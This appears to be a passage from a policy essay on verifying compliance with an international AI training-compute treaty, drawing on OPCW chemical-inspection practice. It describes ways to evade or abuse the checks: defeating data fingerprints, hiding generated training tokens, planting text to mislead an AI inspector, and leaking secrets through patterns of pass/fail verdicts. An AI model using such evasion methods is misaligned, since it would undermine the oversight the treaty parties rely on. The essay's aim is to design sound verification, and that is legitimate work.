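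Checking models against several thresholds would show the developer's growth over time. If widths never decrease, checking 12 successive models against one threshold can produce 13 patterns of verdicts, while four thresholds can produce 1,820. The most the Verifier could learn on average therefore rises from 3.7 bits to 10.8. If a treaty copied the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, checking whether each model was above it would likewise reveal the quarter in which a developer first crossed it.

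The OPCW collects similar information about some chemicals. Every year, states declare how much of each chemical a plant produced, using broad ranges such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes or 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. If a plant's output grows from 900 to 1,100 tonnes, the declarations therefore show the year in which it passed 1,000. The OPCW receives these ranges, but they don't appear in the list of sites that other members can request under the same rules.

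Repetition also makes faint leaks clearer. Suppose a noisy check wrongly fails narrow models 1% of the time and wide models 3% of the time. The Verifier learns almost nothing about a model's width from one result. After 1,000 checks on the same model, it would expect about 10 failures if the model is narrow and 30 if it is wide, so it could easily tell which it is. The parties should therefore decide how often they will run a noisy check before deciding how much leakage per check is acceptable.

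If inspectors arrive whenever a run ends, the timing of even a proper check shows everyone how often the developer finishes training runs. Inspecting on fixed dates, with one verdict for all the runs since the last inspection, would hide this, though the Prover might also have to publish dummy commitments so that nobody could count the real ones.

### When Verifiers pool their answers

A limit of one question per Verifier offers little protection if there are several Verifiers. Eight yes/no questions are enough to find one width among 225 candidates, so eight allied states could ask one each and share the answers. Each state could use the earlier answers to choose its threshold.

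The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids part of this problem by limiting how many inspections each site and state can receive. Plants that make the less tightly controlled chemicals can receive at most two routine inspections a year under each set of rules. Each state also has a combined yearly limit of three plus 5% of its declared sites, or 20 if that is lower. A state with 100 sites therefore receives at most eight of these inspections, and one with 340 or more receives at most 20. These limits stay the same however many other states want inspections, because the OPCW carries out all of them and selects the sites at random, with some weighting. Challenge inspections are exempt from the limit on each site, so an AI treaty that copied the rule would need to decide whether special requests should count.

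An AI treaty could use a shared count of this kind, a fixed schedule, or a single result that goes to every party:

| Remedy | Effect on repeated checks | Effect on pooling | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared count of questions | Limits the total number of answers | Limits all Verifiers together | A friendly state can use up the count to protect a cheat |
| Fixed schedule | Prevents a Verifier from choosing a revealing moment | Helps only if all Verifiers share one schedule | A cheat knows when to expect a check |
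| One result for all parties | Little effect | Leaves Verifiers with no separate answers to combine | Any leak reaches every party |

A shared limit on checks protects the Prover only if it is low. With a limit of eight, the Verifiers could still find the width. To prevent states friendly to the Prover from wasting the checks, the parties can let an inspectorate choose how to use them or choose at random, as the OPCW does for most of its routine inspections.

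On a fixed schedule, the Verifier can date a change only to within three months if checks are quarterly, or a year if they are annual. Longer intervals protect the developer better but give a violator more time. Knowing the dates is less useful to a violator that must publish commitments throughout training, because it can't alter the record just before a check. The parties can also keep the samples unpredictable by drawing them with the coin-flip protocols that Cankaya and colleagues use.

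Sending everyone the same result is the best remedy for pooling. In Cankaya's design, extra splitters on the optical fibre could carry the result to other states. Those states would have to trust a machine they didn't supply, or agree on a few machines to represent them all. They would also receive the same leaks, and a state with no AI industry might be tempted to sell what it learned about a developer to that developer's competitors.

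The parties don't need to limit the use of an exact compute check that every compliant run passes, and doing so would only weaken enforcement. They should limit only the checks that unavoidably reveal a little information each time, such as samples of the training data.

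## Adding new checks after the treaty is signed

A treaty would describe the training methods in use when it was signed. If the inspection equipment could only run the original checks, a developer might eventually pass all of them while breaking the treaty. The parties therefore need a way to add checks, but any such procedure also gives a Verifier another chance to propose checks that the negotiators rejected.

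### How a closed list goes out of date

The program in the running case counts only the tokens in the training data. This works well when a model only processes a large collection of text. In reinforcement learning, though, the model also generates text, and the developer may train on only the best of it. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, even if the developer discards the token.

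Suppose a treaty counts generating training data as part of training. A model with 80 layers and a hidden width of 8,192 generates 10¹⁵ tokens, and the developer trains it on the best 10 trillion. Generating the tokens alone takes about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, which is over the limit. The program counts only the 10 trillion training tokens, gets 3.9 × 10²⁴ operations and returns PASS, so the developer has broken the rule without falsifying any file.

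A closed list of checks also gives a cheating developer time to prepare. If a data check looks for exact fingerprints of forbidden documents, the developer can defeat it by changing one character in each document. A developer that knows the check will never change can safely build its whole operation around such tricks.

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that the chemical weapons protocols of 1997 still largely work because the weapons have not fundamentally changed. They write that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so inspection protocols would need continuous revision. Comparing the fingerprints of two files should still work for many years, but a rule about "reinforcement learning" might have to redefine the term after the next change in training methods.

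### Running newer software on older records

The low-trust design described earlier, in which each side runs its own machine in a sealed room, makes revision easy. The Prover keeps its full records, and the parties can replace the screening software without replacing any hardware.

A Prover that has studied a particular detection method can probably fool it. But if inspectors can reopen old records, a Prover that cheats today must also fool the software they will use in three years, which it cannot study yet. It can't correct its records later, because it has already committed to them. This is a strong deterrent if the Prover expects serious consequences even after a delay, but a weaker one if the illegal model will have given it a decisive advantage by then.

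The parties may use a new method to check old records, but they should not apply a new rule to them. If the treaty has always counted generated tokens, a new program that counts them correctly can fairly be used on runs from earlier years. But if the parties lower the compute limit from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations and run the new check on every old record, a run that used 3 × 10²⁵ operations will fail even though it was legal at the time, and the Verifier will learn roughly how large it was. Reviewers should therefore apply the same-verdict test using the compliant set that was in force when the run took place.

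#### AI inspectors

Some rules can only be checked by understanding what the records say. A treaty might forbid using a model for certain kinds of weapons research, or require models to reason in text that people can read. Keyword searches are easy to evade, and measuring total compute is not enough because a small amount of computing can serve a forbidden purpose. The low-trust design therefore allows AI agents to read the records and judge whether the work was permitted.

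An AI inspector can catch violations that nobody thought to describe in advance, but its verdicts may also depend on things that the treaty permits. For instance, an AI looking for weapons research might be more suspicious of a medical company's ordinary biology work than of a bank's records, in which case its verdicts would reveal something about the developer's business. A cheating Prover also writes much of what the AI reads and could include text intended to mislead it.

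The parties can fix the agent's weights, instructions and random seed, so that both machines reach the same verdict. They can also test it on invented records that are all legal but differ in language, subject and model design. These tests would expose the more obvious biases, but they would not prove that the agent is safe, since reviewers can't justify a neural network's weights one by one.

It also helps to use such judgements sparingly. Once the parties have approved a model, an exact comparison can confirm that a data centre is running it. The AI inspector then only has to judge each new model once, rather than thousands of outputs a day, so it has far fewer opportunities to reveal anything.

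### An auditor that may run any analysis

One version of the low-trust design gives the Verifier even more freedom. The auditing computer receives a sample of the Prover's inputs and outputs, together with the model's weights, and may analyse them in any way. It can release only a signed message confirming that the work complied with the treaty and that re-running it gave the recorded output. The Prover sees every message that leaves, so supporters of this version argue that the Verifier cannot steal secrets.

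The restriction stops the Verifier from copying the weights, because a model with 64 billion parameters would take far too long to send through pass-or-fail messages. But it does not protect small secrets. The auditing program defines what counts as "within the treaty", so the computer can answer any yes/no question about the files it is given. Those files always include the model's hidden width, because nobody can re-run a model without knowing its dimensions. Examining only a small sample of the Prover's traffic doesn't protect this information, because every item in the sample comes with the same model.

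The design also calls for many checks. If *n* random checks all pass, the Verifier can be 95% confident that less than about 3/*n* of the work breaks the rules. At that confidence level, 300 checks a day can rule out a violation rate of 1%, and 10,000 a day can rule out 0.03%. If each of those 10,000 verdicts answered a different question, the Verifier could extract a 2,000-character description of the training recipe, or about 16,000 bits, in two days.

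In practice, about half of those answers would be failures, and an honest Prover would protest well before the first day ended. A careful Verifier would therefore make failures rare. As with the deliberate faults described earlier, the position of a single failure among 10,000 audits is more than enough to convey the exact hidden width. The Prover would see one unexplained failure and could not tell whether it was a mistake, a real violation or a message.

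The Prover can detect this only if it knows what analysis the Verifier's computer is supposed to run and can run it too. The auditor would then have to give up its freedom to choose checks and go back to programs that both sides have signed.

### How the OPCW adds chemicals to its database

The OPCW has been updating the database behind its chemical inspections since 1997, and each new entry gives inspectors something new to look for.

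Under OPCW's *Procedures for the Evaluation of Data* (2023), a laboratory submits its measurements of a chemical. At least three members of a Validation Group who specialize in the measurement technique review them, and three must approve in writing. The group sends accepted entries to the Director-General, who asks the Executive Council, a body of member states, to approve them. Replacing data requires repeating this process, but the Secretariat can correct misprints without it.

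Governments choose the members of the Validation Group. Candidates need expertise in analytical chemistry but do not have to work for one of the OPCW's designated laboratories. An American chaired the group's April 2026 meeting and a Russian coordinated the review of mass spectra, according to OPCW's *Report of the Sixty-First Meeting of the Validation Group* (2026). Rival states can therefore check each other's proposals at the technical stage.

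States get another opportunity before the Council votes. OPCW's *Lists of Newly Validated Data on Non-Scheduled Chemicals* (2025) records that they could request copies of the data and raise concerns in advance, and that none did. The batch included entries from the Validation Group's meetings in September 2024 and April 2025. The Council approved it in July 2025, and OPCW (2026) released it in the January database. The entries therefore took 9 to 16 months to get from technical meeting to released database. At that speed, an AI treaty could keep up with the slower cycles that Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe, but not the faster ones.

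Entries can also be removed from the list. OPCW's *Lists of Approved Data Recommended for Removal* (2025) shows that the Council considered a set of removals at the same session. An AI treaty should have a similar procedure, because a check that was harmless when the parties approved it may start to reveal secrets after developers adopt new designs.

#### The treatment of unscheduled chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention has annexes, called Schedules, that list chemicals and families of chemicals for declaration and inspection. The database originally focused on these scheduled chemicals. *Chemical Analysis in Verification* (Forman and Gregg, 2014) quotes the Director-General's advice that the Secretariat needed data on relevant unscheduled chemicals.

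Inspectors have good reason to include unscheduled chemicals in their search. Some are impurities from making a nerve agent, and others may be all that remains if the agent breaks down before inspectors arrive. But some unscheduled chemicals also have ordinary uses, so searching for them can reveal more about a company's legal business than searching for nerve agents would.

The first large batch had a slow start. OPCW (2017) reports that the Validation Group forwarded a list after a meeting in September 2016, then agreed to remove a set of chemicals from it. A draft decision from May 2017, OPCW's *Lists of New Validated Data of Non-Scheduled Chemicals* (2017), would have made the use of the data during inspections "subject to negotiation" between the inspectors and the inspected state. The Council adopted a stricter decision in October, which later documents cite as requiring the inspected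 state's agreement. The May draft also says that no state had raised concerns before the July session, but it was written two months before that session, so it is poor evidence that every state was content.

The compromise added more chemicals to the database without letting inspectors search for all of them everywhere. The on-site database is a subset of the main one, and a selection program can reduce it further for each inspection. In April 2026, the Validation Group proposed a category for old chemical weapons that would be in the main database but unavailable on site. An AI inspectorate could likewise keep a large research library of ways to cheat and run only the approved checks on its inspection equipment.

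The agreement requirement is less suitable for an AI treaty because a refusal at one site would draw attention to that site, as with the selective refusals discussed earlier. A Prover should instead accept or reject each new check once, for all of its runs.

Some of the unscheduled entries are there to prevent false alarms, because software that doesn't recognise a legal chemical may mistake it for a scheduled one. If the screen names everything the software identifies, the inspectors must either accept more false alarms or see the names of more legal chemicals. A program that reports only a single verdict can avoid this problem, because it can recognise a legal design without naming it.

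#### New instruments and new rules

Adding an instrument can matter as much as adding an entry to the database. The software on the OPCW's main instrument has a restricted mode that shows inspectors only the chemicals it finds in the database, but in 2014 four of the portable instruments on Forman and Gregg's slides were not set up to work in that mode. A treaty that requires a review of every new program should therefore also require one for every new sensor, such as a power meter in a data centre.

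Changing the Schedules has been much slower than updating the database. In 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a nerve agent that the Schedules did not list. Using it was still illegal, because the convention covers any toxic chemical used to cause harm. CBW Events describes two competing proposals that both included the Salisbury agent. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of chemicals, and Russia proposed adding five. The member states agreed on additions in November 2019, about 19 months after the OPCW confirmed the chemical's identity. These were the first additions since the convention came into force more than two decades earlier, according to Chemistry World's *Chemical weapons watchdog to add Novichok agents*.

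The convention could wait that long because it combined a broad prohibition with a detailed list. An AI treaty could likewise state its compute limit in general terms that cover any generation used for training, and put the counting method in an annex that is easier to change. The broad wording should not itself authorise checks, or an inspector could use it to justify almost any question.

### Updating rules inside the chips

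"Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" would enforce rules on the AI chips themselves. A guard processor next to each chip would monitor its work, inside an enclosure designed to reveal tampering. The parties could change the processor's rules with a software update, so a new check could reach every data centre within days. An improper check could spread just as quickly.

The parties would have to decide how many signatures an update needs. Suppose two rival blocs hold two signing keys each and a neutral body holds the fifth. If three signatures are enough, one bloc and the neutral body can install a check that the other bloc opposes. If the chips require four, every update needs at least one signature from each bloc. Requiring all five would also give the neutral body a veto, and a single lost key would block all updates.

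The chips should also reject older versions of the rules, so that nobody can restore a program with a known flaw. Giving the rules an expiry date would force the parties to review them, but it is more dangerous. If the chips stopped working without an update, a state would have to accept whatever the other keyholders had agreed or shut down its own data centres. It is safer for the chips to keep using the last rules that both blocs signed.

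### Four ways to choose later checks

A treaty could close its list, allow amendments, let the Verifier adjust approved checks, or leave the choice to a neutral inspectorate.

| Arrangement | Cost in detection | Cost in confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| Closed list | High: misses new training methods, and a cheat can prepare for every check | None beyond what the original checks reveal |
| List with an amendment procedure | Moderate: new methods may go unchecked for months, and a party may block additions | Low if every addition passes the same-verdict test |
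| Fixed menu with adjustable parameters | Moderate: quick to adjust, but misses whatever the drafters did not foresee | Low only if every permitted setting passes the test |
| Free choice by a neutral inspectorate | Lowest: inspectors can respond immediately | Highest: a yes/no question can be about anything in the files |

How long the uncounted-token loophole in the reinforcement learning example stays open depends on how new checks can be added. Under a closed list, the developer can use it for as long as the treaty lasts. An amendment might close it in about a year. A menu would help only if the drafters had already included a setting for generated tokens. A free inspectorate could write a new program the same day.

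A menu can look safer than it is, because some settings, such as the compute limit, would let the Verifier search for a secret as described earlier. Reviewers need to test the whole range:

P(x, s) = P(y, s) for every pair x and y in the compliant set and every permitted setting s

The number of training steps to re-run would be a good adjustable setting, provided that every honest run passes at any sample size. The Verifier could raise this number when suspicious without learning anything more about a compliant design.

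Adding checks by amendment raises the question of who can block them. If every party has a veto, a party that is cheating can block the check that would catch it, but if a majority is enough, a group of allies can force a rival to accept a check that reveals its secrets. One solution is to let a majority add any check that follows from an existing obligation and passes the same-verdict test. An objecting party could block the addition by producing two compliant models that get different verdicts, but not merely by saying it was uncomfortable with the check. Checks that fail the test, such as noisy data samples, would still need every party's consent.

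This probably offers the best balance for most treaties, with adjustable sample sizes for the checks that can safely have them. The delay is a weakness, so in urgent cases the parties could let a new check run after a short technical review and have it expire within a year unless they confirmed it. They should not shorten the test for leaks, since the Verifier keeps what it has learned even if the check is later removed.

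### Whether a neutral inspectorate would ask better questions

Andersson Sundén and colleagues favour a new international inspectorate modelled partly on the OPCW. They used a database at Uppsala University covering 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In two-party treaties, the states inspected each other in 95% of the mechanisms, and international organisations supplied the inspectors in 4.9%. International organisations supplied them in 47.4% of the mechanisms in treaties with more members.

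The figures only partly support the claim that there is a strong precedent for institutional inspectors in a multilateral AI treaty. Even in the larger treaties, fewer than half of the mechanisms involved such inspectors. The 4.9% represents at most four cases in a dataset of this size, so the tenfold difference is imprecise. The analysis came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, and it measures who carried out inspections, not whether the inspectors asked improper questions. An agreement between only the United States and China would also resemble the two-party treaties more than the larger ones.

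A neutral inspectorate still has good practical advantages. A hundred states could not easily inspect one another, and a government would find it harder to dismiss a neutral finding as political. The inspectorate also has no AI company of its own, so it would gain much less than a rival state from learning a developer's hidden width.

States could still try to use checks to learn secrets, because they would nominate staff, pay the budget and pass on suspicions from their own intelligence agencies. A state that wanted to know about a rival's training data could offer a tip that made a data check seem urgent. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose letting unusual computing activity trigger inspections automatically, mainly because states may be unwilling to accuse a country with powerful allies. Automatic triggers would also give states fewer chances to bring about an inspection with a selective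 tip, provided the parties fixed the triggers in advance.

Individual inspectors could also have motives to extract secrets. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, international inspectors earn $80,000–130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI earn perhaps $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW limits its staff to seven years. If an AI inspectorate copied that limit, its experts would regularly leave for jobs with the developers they had inspected or their competitors. They would have little to sell if they had seen only PASS or FAIL results for an agreed list of checks, but they might know a great deal after seven years of choosing checks freely.

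An honest inspectorate can also ask too much because it wants to catch cheats. Knowing a model's width, data mixture and training recipe would help it notice something unusual, so it has a reason to ask about all three. Its files would then hold every country's answers, making them an obvious target for spies. A neutral inspectorate is therefore better suited to deciding when to run the approved checks and which records to sample than to writing new questions on its own authority.
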